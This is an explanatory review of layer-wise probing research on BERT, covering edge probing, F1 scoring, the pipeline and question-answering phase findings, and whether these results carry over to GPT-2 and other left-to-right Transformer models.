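# Whether layer-wise probing results from BERT hold for GPT-2 and other Transformer language models

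## BERT, GPT-2 and what probing a layer means

Most of what researchers know about which layer of a language model carries which kind of linguistic information comes from BERT, which Google released in 2018. In BERT, every word can draw on the words on both sides of it. Most language models now in use, including the ones behind the big chatbots, work strictly from left to right, and it isn't obvious that results from BERT hold for them.

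The BERT results come from a simple method called probing. Researchers take the numbers the model has computed for a word at some layer and train a small classifier (the probe) to predict a fact about the word from those numbers alone, such as whether it is a noun. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the model that fact is easy to read. Li (2022) notes in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* that so much of this work went into BERT and its close relatives that the subfield is commonly called BERTology. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a natural first left-to-right model to test because its smallest version has almost the same shape as the smaller BERT.

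### Tokens, layers and hidden states

BERT and GPT-2 are both Transformers, the type of neural network that has dominated language processing since about 2018. A Transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words ("pineapples" might become "pinea" and "pples"). It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, apart from a code for its position. A stack of layers then rewrites the vectors one layer at a time, and a token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) counts the looked-up vectors as layer 0, so a model with 12 layers yields 13 vectors per token.

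Each layer has two main parts. The first is self-attention, the only place where tokens exchange information. For each token, the layer assigns a weight to every token it may draw on, with the weights adding up to one, and then blends information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. BERT-base does this twelve times in parallel in each layer, with different weights each time. The second part is a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector on its own.

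BERT lets each token draw on every token in the input, whereas GPT-2 gives all later tokens an attention weight of zero. At every layer, GPT-2's hidden state for "bank" is therefore the same in "The bank of the river flooded" and "The bank refused the loan", because the two sentences differ only after that word. BERT's states for "bank" can differ between the sentences from layer 1 upwards. GPT-2 can represent the river only in the states of "river" and the words after it. Anyone comparing the two models has to consider this when choosing which token's state to read.

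### BERT-base and GPT-2 small side by side

What a token can see also limits what the model can usefully learn to predict. A left-to-right model can learn by predicting the next word because it can't see that word yet. If BERT had the same task, each word could indirectly "see itself" through its neighbours, making the task trivial, as *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) explains. BERT is instead trained by masked language modelling, in which it predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from everything around them. Of the chosen tokens, 80% are replaced with a special marker, 10% are replaced with a random token and 10% stay as they are, so that the model doesn't come to depend on a marker that never appears in ordinary text. BERT was also trained to predict whether the second of two passages really followed the first, which was true half the time.

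GPT-2 was trained with one objective, which OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes as predicting the next word from all the previous ones. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes the training text. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three karma points, then removed every Wikipedia page because many test sets draw on Wikipedia. About three-quarters of BERT's training text, however, came from Wikipedia.

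| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 |
| Numbers in each hidden state | 768 | 768 |
| Parameters (the values that training adjusts) | 110 million | 124 million |
| A token can draw on | all tokens in the input | itself and earlier tokens |
| Training objective | hidden words; whether one passage follows another | the next token |
| Training text | books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words) | about 8 million web pages (40 GB), no Wikipedia |
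| Different tokens in the vocabulary | 30,000 | 50,257 |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

The literature gives two parameter counts for the same model, GPT-2 small. Radford and colleagues reported 117 million, a figure OpenAI later corrected, and Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*, lists 124 million.

BERT-base and GPT-2 small have the same shape because both follow the original GPT. Devlin and colleagues gave BERT-base the same size as that model so that they could compare the two, and Radford and colleagues describe their smallest model as equivalent to it. The architectures of BERT-base and the original GPT were nearly identical except for which other tokens each token could attend to. GPT-2 differs slightly more from BERT-base because its designers also moved the normalisation step, which rescales the vectors, to a different place within the layer. If BERT-base and GPT-2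 small turn out to have different layer profiles, the direction of reading could explain the difference, but so could the training objective, the text or the vocabulary, and a comparison of these two models alone can't separate these causes.

Everything so far concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from unlabelled text. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer for a particular task, such as marking the answer to a question in a passage, and continue training the whole model on labelled examples. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pre-training. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning BERT on a standard question-answering dataset took about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised chips. A fine-tuned model has the same layers as the pre-trained one but different hidden states, and a probe can read either.

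### How a probe works

The procedure for one property, say part of speech, goes like this:

1. Freeze the model, so that none of its parameters can change. Without this step the training in step 3 would rearrange the model's states to suit the task, and the result would describe the rearranged model.
2. Run sentences with known labels through the model and keep the hidden states of a single layer.
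3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from those states.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that were not in its training data, and record the score.
5. Start again with a fresh classifier for the next layer, until every layer has a score.

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, worked in this way, with the output of one layer at a time. Other studies let a single probe draw on several layers at once and then ask which ones it relied on. The two designs can place the same property at different layers, so it matters which of them produced a given number.

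Step 2 is awkward in practice because linguists label words, while the states belong to tokens, and the two don't line up. An annotated corpus may split "don't" into "do" and "n't", while a model's tokeniser splits it elsewhere or not at all. BERT and GPT-2 also split the same word differently, so before probing, the experimenter has to work out which tokens cover each labelled word, separately for each model.

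### Edge probing and its tasks

A part of speech belongs to one word, a grammatical relation links two, and a full parse covers the whole sentence. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) puts all these kinds of task into one format, edge probing, which most later work on BERT's layers borrowed or adapted. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two marked spans (runs of neighbouring tokens) and a label. The probe receives only the hidden states inside the marked spans. It combines the states in each span into one vector using learned weights, and a small two-layer network then makes a yes-or-no decision for each possible label.

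The format is informative because the probe sees only the marked spans. A probe that sees only the state of "brand" can't look at the word before it. If the probe does better than the word alone would allow, the model must already have moved information about the surrounding words into that state.

The marked spans in the examples below are in bold. All the examples except the semantic-role sentence come from Tenney, Xia and colleagues' table of tasks.

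| Task | What the probe predicts | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | the word class of one word | The important thing about Disney is that it is a global **brand** | noun |
| Constituents | the type of phrase that a group of words forms | The important thing about Disney is that it **is a global brand** | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | the grammatical function of one word relative to the word it depends on | **Atmosphere** is always **fun** | subject |
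| Entity type | the kind of thing a name refers to | The important thing about **Disney** is that it is a global brand | organisation |
| Semantic role | the part a participant plays in an event | **Mary** **pushed** John | agent (the one who pushes) |
| Coreference | whether two expressions refer to the same thing | The important thing about **Disney** is that **it** is a global brand | yes |
| Relation classification | the real-world relation between two things | The **burst** has been caused by water hammer **pressure** | cause and effect, with the pressure as cause |

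The suite's eighth task is semantic proto-roles, in which the probe predicts finer attributes of a participant, such as whether Mary was aware that she was pushing.

The probe is given the spans and only has to label them, so its scores are not comparable with those of a parser or named-entity recogniser, which must also find the spans. The tasks also have very different amounts of training data, with about 2.1 million labelled words for part-of-speech tagging and about 6,900 examples for relation classification.

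Researchers usually count part of speech, constituents and dependencies as syntax (how words combine into sentences) and the later rows of the table as semantics (what the sentences mean), but the two overlap. Tenney and colleagues point out that the core semantic roles, such as the pusher and the pushed, are closely tied to syntax, and that many relation examples can be identified from a keyword such as "caused". When they gave the probe only a list of the words in the sentence, with no word order or contextual states, it captured more than 70% of what the states of ELMo, an older model that isn't a Transformer, added on the relation task. So a high score on a task described as semantic need not mean that the layer holds anything deep about meaning.

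The format also makes the two models less comparable than they seem. In the relation example, GPT-2's state for "burst" can't reflect "caused" or "pressure", because both come later. Any information GPT-2 encodes about the relation must therefore be in its state for "pressure", while BERT could encode it in the state for either word.

### F1, and what counts as a good score

Most of these studies report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Suppose a test set contains 160 organisations and the probe answers "organisation" 100 times, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 80/100 = 0.8 and recall is 80/160 = 0.5. F1 is their harmonic mean:

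F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62

Papers usually multiply F1 by 100, so they would report this score as 62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a probe can't get a high F1 just by labelling everything "organisation", or by assigning labels only when its confidence is very high.

F1 can be averaged across labels in two ways. Micro-averaged F1 pools all decisions, so common labels dominate. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the per-label scores, so every label counts equally. The entity task has 18 types, so a probe that never found the rarest type could have a macro-averaged F1 of at most 94.4, while its micro-averaged F1 would barely change. Tenney and colleagues report micro-averages and van Aken and colleagues report macro-averages, so their scores for the same task should not be compared directly.

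A raw F1 score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Tenney and colleagues scored 88.4 on part of speech using only BERT-base's layer 0 vectors, which contain no context, because most English words are nearly always the same part of speech. A probe with access to all the layers scored 96.7. For relation classification, the same two scores were 57.4 and 82.0. A score of 88 at a middle layer would therefore be remarkable for relation classification but no better than the baseline for part of speech. Here, a property is decodable when a probe predicts it better from the hidden states than from a suitable baseline of this kind.

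### What a successful probe leaves open

A score well above the baseline shows that a probe can extract the information from that layer, but not that training put it there. When Tenney and colleagues replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word level with random ones, the probes still improved significantly on the context-free baseline. ELMo's learned weights accounted for over 70% of its gains over that baseline, and the architecture accounted for the rest. Li also raises the concern that a powerful probe may learn the task from the labelled examples. A poor score is ambiguous too, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't detect.

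The bigger limitation is that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. Tenney and colleagues warn in their paper on BERT's pipeline that finding a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used". After "The car behind those trees", for example, the next word should be "is". A probe might read "singular" from the hidden state of "car" with perfect accuracy, while the model still predicts "are" because its prediction follows the nearest noun. The probe's score would be the same if the model predicted "is". To find out whether the model uses the information, an experimenter has to alter the hidden states and see whether the predictions change.

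## What was found in BERT and how GPT-2 was first compared

The suggestion that GPT-2's layers work like BERT's goes back to half a page in a paper on question answering. Van Aken and colleagues found that BERT goes through four phases when it answers a question. They then looked at GPT-2's hidden states, without training any probes on them, saw something similar, and concluded that their findings held for other Transformers too. But people usually want to apply broader findings about BERT to GPT-2, and the best known of these comes from a different team.

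### The pipeline order in BERT

Tenney and colleagues ran the eight edge-probing tasks on frozen versions of BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers). They used two methods to locate each task among the layers. In the first, a probe received all the layers at once and learned how much weight to give each. In the second, a series of probes received the layers cumulatively from the bottom up, which showed how much each additional layer raised the score.

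Both measures put part of speech earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT seemed to have learned much the same order as the "classical pipeline" of older language-processing software, in which each program's output fed the next.

Only five of the eight tasks have a clear place in this order. For relation classification and semantic proto-roles, the probe spread its weights almost evenly over the layers, and its score kept improving nearly to the top of the model. For entity types, the two measures give different results: many examples needed only layer 1, but the learned weights leaned slightly towards the high layers. The paper's abstract puts entity labelling between parsing and semantic roles, but the results section leaves it out when describing the order. Finding entity types unusually early or late in GPT-2 would therefore barely contradict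 the BERT results.

Syntax was also easier to localise than meaning. The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while those for semantic tasks tended to spread across the whole network. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents these semantic properties poorly or whether they are harder to localise in any model.

The layer numbers depend heavily on the measure. In BERT-large, most of the improvement in score came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts, because a probe can label many easy examples correctly from shallow statistics, while difficult ones need the later layers. Layer numbers from GPT-2 and BERT are therefore comparable only if they were obtained in the same way.

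The tasks appeared in the same general order in BERT-base as in BERT-large, each at roughly the same relative depth. For instance, a task centred on layer 16 of BERT-large would be centred on about layer 8 of BERT-base. Tenney and colleagues call this a "stretching effect". It's a good reason to compare models by relative depth, but both BERTs were trained on the same text with the same objective, so it doesn't show that a model trained differently would have the tasks at the same relative depths.

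The order is also an average over many sentences, and single sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" is a baseball team, but the probes on BERT-base first labelled it as a place. According to Tenney and colleagues' poster for the same study, the probe for semantic roles had identified "toronto" as the target of "smoked" by layers 2 to 3, and the entity label changed from place to organisation in layers 3 to 7. The semantic role was therefore settled before the entity type, though it normally comes later.

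In another sentence, "china today" is the name of a television network. The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. They switched to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and to organisation in layers 4 to 5, and began to label the network as the agent of the sentence in layers 6 to 9. These revisions do follow the usual order, but the part of speech, which is settled in the lowest layers for most words, stayed wrong for several layers. Tenney and colleagues used a filter to find ambiguous sentences like these, so the examples show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

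They described the work as exploratory and wrote that further research would have to establish how far the trends hold in general. The paper's only result from outside BERT is in the appendix, for ELMo, and it doesn't show the sequence. ELMo has two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors, and the lower one was the most informative for every task. This isn't strong evidence against generality, because two layers leave little room for an order of five steps.

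### A similar picture from whole sentences

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) reached similar conclusions in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* using a different kind of task. They trained probes to predict ten properties of whole sentences from BERT-base's state for a single token, a marker that BERT's input format places at the start. They summarize their results as surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

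Their scores fit the first part of this summary best. The probe for which words a sentence contains reached 69.8 at layer 4 and fell to 42.8 by layer 11. The best layers for syntax and meaning overlap much more. The probes for the depth of the syntax tree and for whether the subject is singular or plural both did best at layer 6, although Jawahar and colleagues count the second as semantic. A test of sensitivity to word order, which they count as syntactic, peaked at layer 9.

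They also tested subject-verb agreement by hiding the verb and predicting its number from the state at that position. When no noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and verb, the score was already 90.9 at layer 1. With one such noun between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", the score rose from 40.4 at layer 1 to 75.7 at layer 8. The layer at which a property becomes readable therefore depends on how hard the examples are, so comparing two models on different sentences could show a difference in depth that is due to the sentences rather than the models.

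The whole-sentence design wouldn't work on GPT-2, whose state for an opening marker would be the same for every sentence.

### Four phases in question answering

The studies above used pre-trained models. van Aken and colleagues wanted to know what happens inside a model that has been fine-tuned for a demanding task, and chose three question-answering datasets that differ a great deal:

- SQuAD has 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and the answer to each is a stretch of text in the passage.
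- HotpotQA has 112,000 questions that require the model to combine facts from different parts of a long text.
- bAbI is a collection of 20 artificial toy tasks with short texts and a vocabulary of only 230 words.

They used BERT-base for SQuAD and bAbI, and BERT-large for HotpotQA, where BERT-base did too poorly. HotpotQA's texts average 900 words, more than BERT can take in, so they cut down the distracting material. They also made an easier version with only the sentences needed for the answer.

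Their evidence came from plots and probes. For the plots, they took the states of all tokens after a given layer and reduced each state to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then looked at which tokens lay close together. To check that the groups weren't an artefact of the reduction, they ran a clustering algorithm on the full vectors and found corresponding groups. But they had set the number of clusters to match what they saw in the plots, so the check wasn't fully independent.

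The probes covered five tasks. Entity type, coreference and relation classification came from the edge-probing suite. Van Aken and colleagues added question type (whether the question asks for a person, place, number and so on) and supporting facts (whether a given sentence is needed to answer the question). None of the five is syntactic, so this study can't show whether syntax comes before meaning in BERT or any other model.

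One of their examples comes from bAbI and asks "What is Emily afraid of?" The passage opens with "Wolves are afraid of cats. Sheep are afraid of wolves." The information that Emily is a wolf comes only in the sixth of its eight sentences. The answer is "cats", and BERT's states change roughly as follows:

1. **Topical clusters.** In the early layers, words on similar topics lie close together, much as they do in older word vectors that ignore context. Most of the probes score poorly here.
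2. **Entities linked to their mentions and attributes.** In the middle layers the groups depend on the passage. "Emily" now lies near "wolf" and "wolves". In an example from SQuAD, "detention" lies near "schools" and the countries whose schools use it.
3. **Question matched to supporting facts.** The tokens of the question move into the same region as "Wolves are afraid of cats".
4. **Answer separated.** In the last layers most of the earlier groups dissolve, and "cats" stands apart from the other tokens.

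The probe scores fit this account fairly well for SQuAD and bAbI. Entity types reached their best score first, coreference and relations peaked later, and supporting facts were easiest to identify in the last layers. The fit is worse for HotpotQA. In the first five layers, the probe for supporting facts always predicted the more common label, and it never scored high in later layers. Van Aken and colleagues take this as a sign of why BERT does badly on HotpotQA, which is plausible, but it also means that the probes give little support for the matching phase on that dataset.

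Van Aken and colleagues drew the boundaries between the phases by looking at plots. They note that the tasks overlap, and that in some examples the question's tokens cluster with the supporting fact in lower layers. When the model was confident but wrong, the plots showed the usual phases centred on the wrong fact. When it had little confidence, the phases could disappear, and the tokens mostly stayed in one cluster or kept their topical groups into the late layers. A fair test on another model would therefore have to separate the questions it answers well from those it answers with little confidence.

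The same experiments led to the claim that fine-tuning changes little. In BERT-base, the scores for entities, coreference and relations were almost the same before and after fine-tuning. On question type, the model fine-tuned on SQuAD outperformed the pre-trained one from layer 5 upwards, while the model fine-tuned on bAbI lost some of this information, probably because bAbI's fixed sentence patterns make it possible to find the answer without it. The main exception was BERT-large after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, whose last layers lost much of the information about entities and coreference that the pre-trained model retained in those layers.

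A year later, *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter et al., 2020) turned the plots into an interactive tool and reported that the models match questions with facts in the third quarter of their layers. The tool included only BERT models, and the paper still listed GPT-2 as future work.

### What the GPT-2 comparison consisted of

For the original comparison, van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the same three datasets. The baselines in this table are earlier question-answering systems.

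| Dataset | Baseline | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 87.9 | 74.9 |
| HotpotQA with distracting sentences | 66.0 | 56.8 | 54.0 |
| HotpotQA with supporting facts only | 66.0 | 80.4 | 64.6 |
| bAbI | 42.0 | 93.4 | 99.9 |

GPT-2 did better than BERT on the toy tasks, where most of BERT's errors came from two tasks about positions and directions. On the natural questions, it did worse than BERT and even the earlier systems. Part of the difference on HotpotQA may be due to size, because the BERT analysed there had twice as many layers. On SQuAD, GPT-2 may have done worse because it processes text only from left to right. The output layer has to identify the answer from the states of the answer's own tokens, and in GPT-2 these states can't include information from later in the passage.

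van Aken and colleagues then made the same kind of plot for GPT-2 and left the probes for future work. They immediately ran into a difference. In almost every layer, GPT-2's first token lay far away from all the others, so that the plot showed one token on one side and everything else on the other. They left this token out of the reduction in order to see any structure among the rest.

The paper's only GPT-2 plot shows the last layer for the question about Emily. The question and the supporting fact are separated from the other tokens, as in BERT. But "Sheep are afraid of wolves" is also separated, although it's irrelevant to the answer, and "cats" isn't separated from the rest of its sentence, unlike in BERT's last layers.

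The order of the sentences makes it hard to tell whether the missing separation of "cats" is evidence against a fourth phase in GPT-2. "Wolves are afraid of cats" opens the passage, and "Emily is a wolf" comes five sentences later. GPT-2's state for "cats" there can't contain the fact that Emily is a wolf, at any layer, however well the model solves the task. If GPT-2 computes the answer, it has to do so at a later token.

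The model's output layer also matters. For bAbI, van Aken and colleagues tried one that chooses an answer for the whole input and another that marks a span of text, but they don't specify which one the plot shows. With the first, no single token has to be separated from the others. With the second, they appended all the possible answers to the end of the passage, so GPT-2 could have separated "cats" in that list from the other tokens without moving the earlier "cats".

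Even GPT-2's apparent resemblance to BERT could be an effect of sentence position. Van Aken and colleagues mention that the first token of the input was often the question word, which implies that the question came before the passage. The input would then begin with the question, followed by "Wolves are afraid of cats" and "Sheep are afraid of wolves", and GPT-2 may have separated these three sentences from the rest because of their position rather than their content. This is plausible because the same paper shows BERT's tokens still grouped by sentence at layer 7 and attributes this to the position codes added before layer 1. Position alone wouldn't explain the result if "Emily is a wolf" was also separated, but it is unclear whether it was, because the paper's text refers to supporting facts in the plural and the plot's caption to only one. Shuffling the sentences and plotting the states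 again would have helped to test whether position was the cause.

### From one plot to "other Transformer networks"

From this comparison van Aken and colleagues concluded that their findings "hold true for other Transformer networks as well", and called it an initial observation that further probing should confirm. They didn't set out the steps in between, but the conclusion needs something like these:

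1. BERT goes through four phases when it answers a question.
2. GPT-2's last layer separates the question and the supporting fact from the other tokens, as BERT does.
3. This resemblance shows that GPT-2 goes through the same phases.
4. Whatever BERT and GPT-2 have in common, other Transformers have too.

The claim about BERT is reasonable for SQuAD and bAbI, though people judged the phases by eye. The observation about GPT-2's last layer is accurate but incomplete, because GPT-2 also separated an irrelevant sentence.

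This resemblance isn't enough to conclude that GPT-2 goes through the same phases as BERT. A phase is defined by what comes before and after it, and the plot covers only one layer. van Aken and colleagues evidently looked at other layers, since they describe the odd first token in them, but they don't report any topical clusters or linked entities there. The layer they plot is GPT-2's last, and it looks more like BERT's earlier matching of question and facts than like BERT's last layers, which separate the answer. The plot is compatible with GPT-2 going through the phases later than BERT, lacking the last one, or completing it at a different token.

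There is also no comparison with GPT-2 before fine-tuning or with random weights, so it's unclear whether the grouping has anything to do with answering questions. The plot doesn't test most of what van Aken and colleagues found with probes in BERT. It doesn't show whether a probe could read entity types, coreference or relations from GPT-2, at which layers, or whether fine-tuning would change the result.

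Even if GPT-2 had matched BERT perfectly, their agreement would be weak evidence about Transformers in general. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, the BERT models have 12 or 24, and all of them were trained mainly on English text. Later models differ in size, training data and details of architecture, and each of these differences could change what happens at which layer.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) covers many more models but relies on a similar kind of resemblance. It examines the geometry of the hidden states in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama without training probes. In the early layers, the vectors that stand out "repel", and many of them belong to function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). In later layers, vectors that "attract" become the majority. The paper links this change to the pipeline's move from syntax to meaning. That makes a shared layered structure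 more likely, but probes would still be needed to connect the change in which words stand out with grammatical relations becoming readable before coreference.

### Five claims that can fail separately

"The findings transfer to GPT-2" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

| Claim | What it asserts about the other model | What would refute it |
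|---|---|---|
| Presence | A property decodable in BERT is decodable there too | Probes that succeed on BERT fail to beat the baseline at every layer, and at every token that could hold the information |
| Order | Properties become decodable in the same sequence, with syntax before meaning | On average, semantic roles or coreference become decodable no later than part of speech and dependencies |
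| Place | A property is most decodable at the same relative depth | The best relative depth differs by clearly more than it does between BERT-base and BERT-large |
| Phase | After fine-tuning for question answering, the model goes through BERT's four phases | On questions that the model answers correctly, a phase is missing or comes in a different position |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning changes little of the general linguistic information in the layers | Scores for entities, coreference and relations fall well below those of the same model before fine-tuning, across many layers |

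The presence claim is the easiest to satisfy, and the order and place claims can be true only if it is. The order claim can hold even when the place claim fails. Suppose dependencies were most decodable at layer 6 and coreference at layer 9 in BERT-base, but at layers 3 and 6 in another 12-layer model. The order would be the same, but both properties would be most decodable three layers earlier, a quarter of the model's depth.

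Some possible GPT-2 results would be little or no evidence of a difference from BERT. If a semantic role can be identified at an earlier layer than an entity type in one sentence, that doesn't contradict the claim about order, because the same happens in BERT with "toronto". An unexpected position for relation classification would be weak evidence, since that task has no clear position in BERT. If fine-tuning GPT-2 removed information only from the last layers, that would match what happened to BERT-large on HotpotQA.

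The choice of which tokens to examine matters most when testing the phase claim. A test that looks for the answer only at its first appearance in the passage could miss the fourth phase in any left-to-right model, because the states at that point cannot reflect a decisive sentence that comes later. The experimenter would have to place the supporting facts before the answer, or read the states of tokens that come after both.

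## Choosing models and hidden states that can be compared

BERT-base and GPT-2 small are the right models for testing van Aken and colleagues' claim, since the claim is about them. They're less useful for explaining the result, because each of their differences could change what a probe finds at a given layer:

- GPT-2's attention mask, the rule that hides later tokens, should lower its scores at every layer on tasks that depend on later words.
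- The training objective gives the top layers different work. BERT's last state for a word is the basis for predicting that same word, while GPT-2's is the basis for predicting the next one.
- GPT-2's training text left out Wikipedia, so BERT may simply know more of the people and places in an entity task.
- The tokenisers treat capital letters differently. Tenney and colleagues used versions of BERT that turn all text into lower case, whereas GPT-2's tokeniser keeps capitals. A capital letter is a strong hint that a word is a name, and GPT-2 has this hint at layer 0.
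- Layer normalisation comes at different points. BERT rescales each state at the end of every layer, so its states stay on a similar scale. GPT-2 rescales only a working copy at the start of each part of a layer and adds the output to a running total, which can grow from layer to layer.

Suppose entity types were most decodable at layer 6 of BERT-base and at layer 3 of GPT-2. The place claim would be false for this pair, whatever the cause. Differences in capital letters, the mask or the training text could each explain the earlier peak in GPT-2. Identifying the cause requires models that differ in fewer ways, and a few research teams have trained such models.

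### Same data and architecture, different objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained three Transformers with the same architecture, training sentences and initial weights. Each had six layers and 512 numbers per hidden state. They trained one to predict the next token, one on masked language modelling, and one to translate from English. For the translation model, they analysed only the part that processes the English sentence. Their findings held when they repeated the experiments with 2.5 to 38 million sentences and with different initial weights.

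They first wanted to know how much a token's state still reveals about which token it is. They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters. Each occurrence then had a token T and a cluster C, and they estimated the mutual information between the two:

I(T; C) = H(T) − H(T | C)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the token before you know the cluster, and H(T | C) is the uncertainty after. Suppose there are four equally common words: "is", "are", "was" and "were". The uncertainty about the word is then 2 bits. If every cluster contains only one of the words, knowing the cluster removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If some clusters mix "is" and "are" evenly and the rest mix "was" and "were" evenly, you learn only the tense from the cluster, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

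In the next-token model, this quantity fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. In the masked model it fell at first but rose again in the top two layers. In the translation model it fell much more gently and did not recover. Voita and colleagues also measured how much information the states carried about the token the model had to predict, and this rose towards the top in both language models. For example, in "the car stopped", the next-token model's state for "car" carries less and less information about "car" and more and more about what might follow. The masked model's state loses information about "car" as it takes in the context, then regains some of it in the top two layers.

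Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from samples of such long vectors, so they also checked the result another way. They mixed the states of a word with those of ten similar words and counted how many of each state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The resulting curves looked much like those for mutual information.

They used the same method for supertags, detailed word classes that specify what a word combines with on its left and right. In the masked model, supertags mattered less in the higher layers. In the next-token model, the left-hand part of the tag first gained importance and then lost it as information about the coming words formed.

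The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the objective, but the next-token model also had a left-to-right mask, and the masked model trained for a fixed million steps while the others trained until they converged. Like the masked model, the translation model had access to words on both sides, yet word identity didn't return in its top layers. The return in the masked model therefore probably comes from having to predict the word rather than from access to both sides. The experiment has no similar control for the steep fall in the next-token model, which could be due to the objective, the mask or both.

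For GPT-2, these results mainly cast doubt on the claim about where properties appear. Properties of the current word should peak somewhere below the top layers, where the model is already predicting the next word. The results are weaker evidence about whether the properties are present, because nearest neighbours depend on whatever dominates a state, and a probe can detect a property that has little effect on which states lie close together.

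In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) trained and probed versions of BERT-base that differed only in what the model had to predict. Some of the targets had no obvious connection with language, such as a number calculated from the character codes of the masked word. They probed every layer on nine sentence-level tasks, using the hidden state of BERT's opening [CLS] token. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for four of the tasks.

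| What the model learned to predict | Depth of the syntax tree | Whether two neighbouring words were swapped | Tense of the main verb | Number of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden word | 41.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Which words were shuffled or replaced | 45.2 | 91.3 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| The first character of the hidden word | 43.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| A number from the word's character codes | 43.3 | 82.7 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
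| A random number | 39.6 | 68.9 | 72.1 | 74.3 |

Apart from the random target, the objectives produce nearly the same probing scores, and the model with the largest advantage was trained on a task very similar to the probing task. Alajrami and Aletras conclude that data and model size may matter more than the objective. This is speculation, because they didn't vary the data and their smaller models scored about as well on many tasks.

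Results from their smaller models also cast some doubt on the probes. The probe scored 86.1 on tense for an eight-layer model trained on random numbers, and 85.9 for one trained with masked language modelling. Random numbers can't teach a model anything about tense, so the probe probably learned much of this task from its own 100,000 training sentences.

The two studies are compatible, because the objective may have little effect on whether a property can be decoded somewhere in the model but a large effect on which layers it can be decoded from. Alajrami and Aletras' best-layer scores measure only the first effect, and all their models could use context on both sides. Comparisons of BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA also don't settle what happens in left-to-right models, because both of those models learn from context on both sides too.

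### Paired models

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) released the Ettin suite with all of its training data. The suite is the closest thing to a purpose-built comparison, with bidirectional and left-to-right models in matching sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same architecture and were trained on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens. The two 150-million-parameter models have 22 layers each, and their hidden states are the same size as those of BERT-base and GPT-2 small. Weller and colleagues also saved each model at 236 points during training, so one could check when a difference between the layer profiles appears.

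The two models in an Ettin pair share their data, tokeniser and placement of normalisation, so none of these can explain a difference in their probing results. The models still differ in both attention mask and training objective. These are hard to separate because next-token prediction is trivial for a model that attends to both sides. But a left-to-right model could be trained to guess hidden words from the preceding words alone. Comparing it with the encoder would show the effect of the attention mask, and comparing it with the decoder would show the effect of the objective.

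Weller and colleagues also converted trained left-to-right models into bidirectional ones by allowing attention to both sides and training them to predict masked words for another 50 billion tokens. The converted models still performed worse than those that had been bidirectional from the start. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an originally bidirectional model with 400 million parameters beat a converted one with 1 billion.

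*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that next-token training followed by masked training works better than masked training alone, in experiments with about 100 billion tokens. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Weller and colleagues switched objectives only at the end of a much longer training run. This matters for probing because a converted model was first trained on a different objective, so its layers may not resemble those of a model that was always bidirectional.

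Both papers evaluate models on practical tasks. There doesn't seem to be a published layer-by-layer probing study of the Ettin pairs, although the models are freely available. Such a study would be the best way to find out why profiles differ, but it couldn't replace the comparison of BERT with GPT-2, because the Ettin models have a newer architecture and far more training.

### What GPT-2's state for "today" can't contain

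Even when the models are well chosen, their hidden states for the same word may be hard to compare because they may draw on different information. In Tenney and colleagues' example "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is a television network, BERT's state at "today" can depend on the whole sentence. GPT-2's state there depends only on "china today", so it would be the same if the sentence continued "is a different country".

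A probe therefore has to give "today" the same label in both sentences, and will get one of them wrong. If 90% of the test sentences that open with "china today" are about the country and 10% are about the network, no probe on this state can score above 90% on them. The later words "cnn interview" make a television network more likely, but the sentence could still be about the country, since China could have blacked out an interview today.

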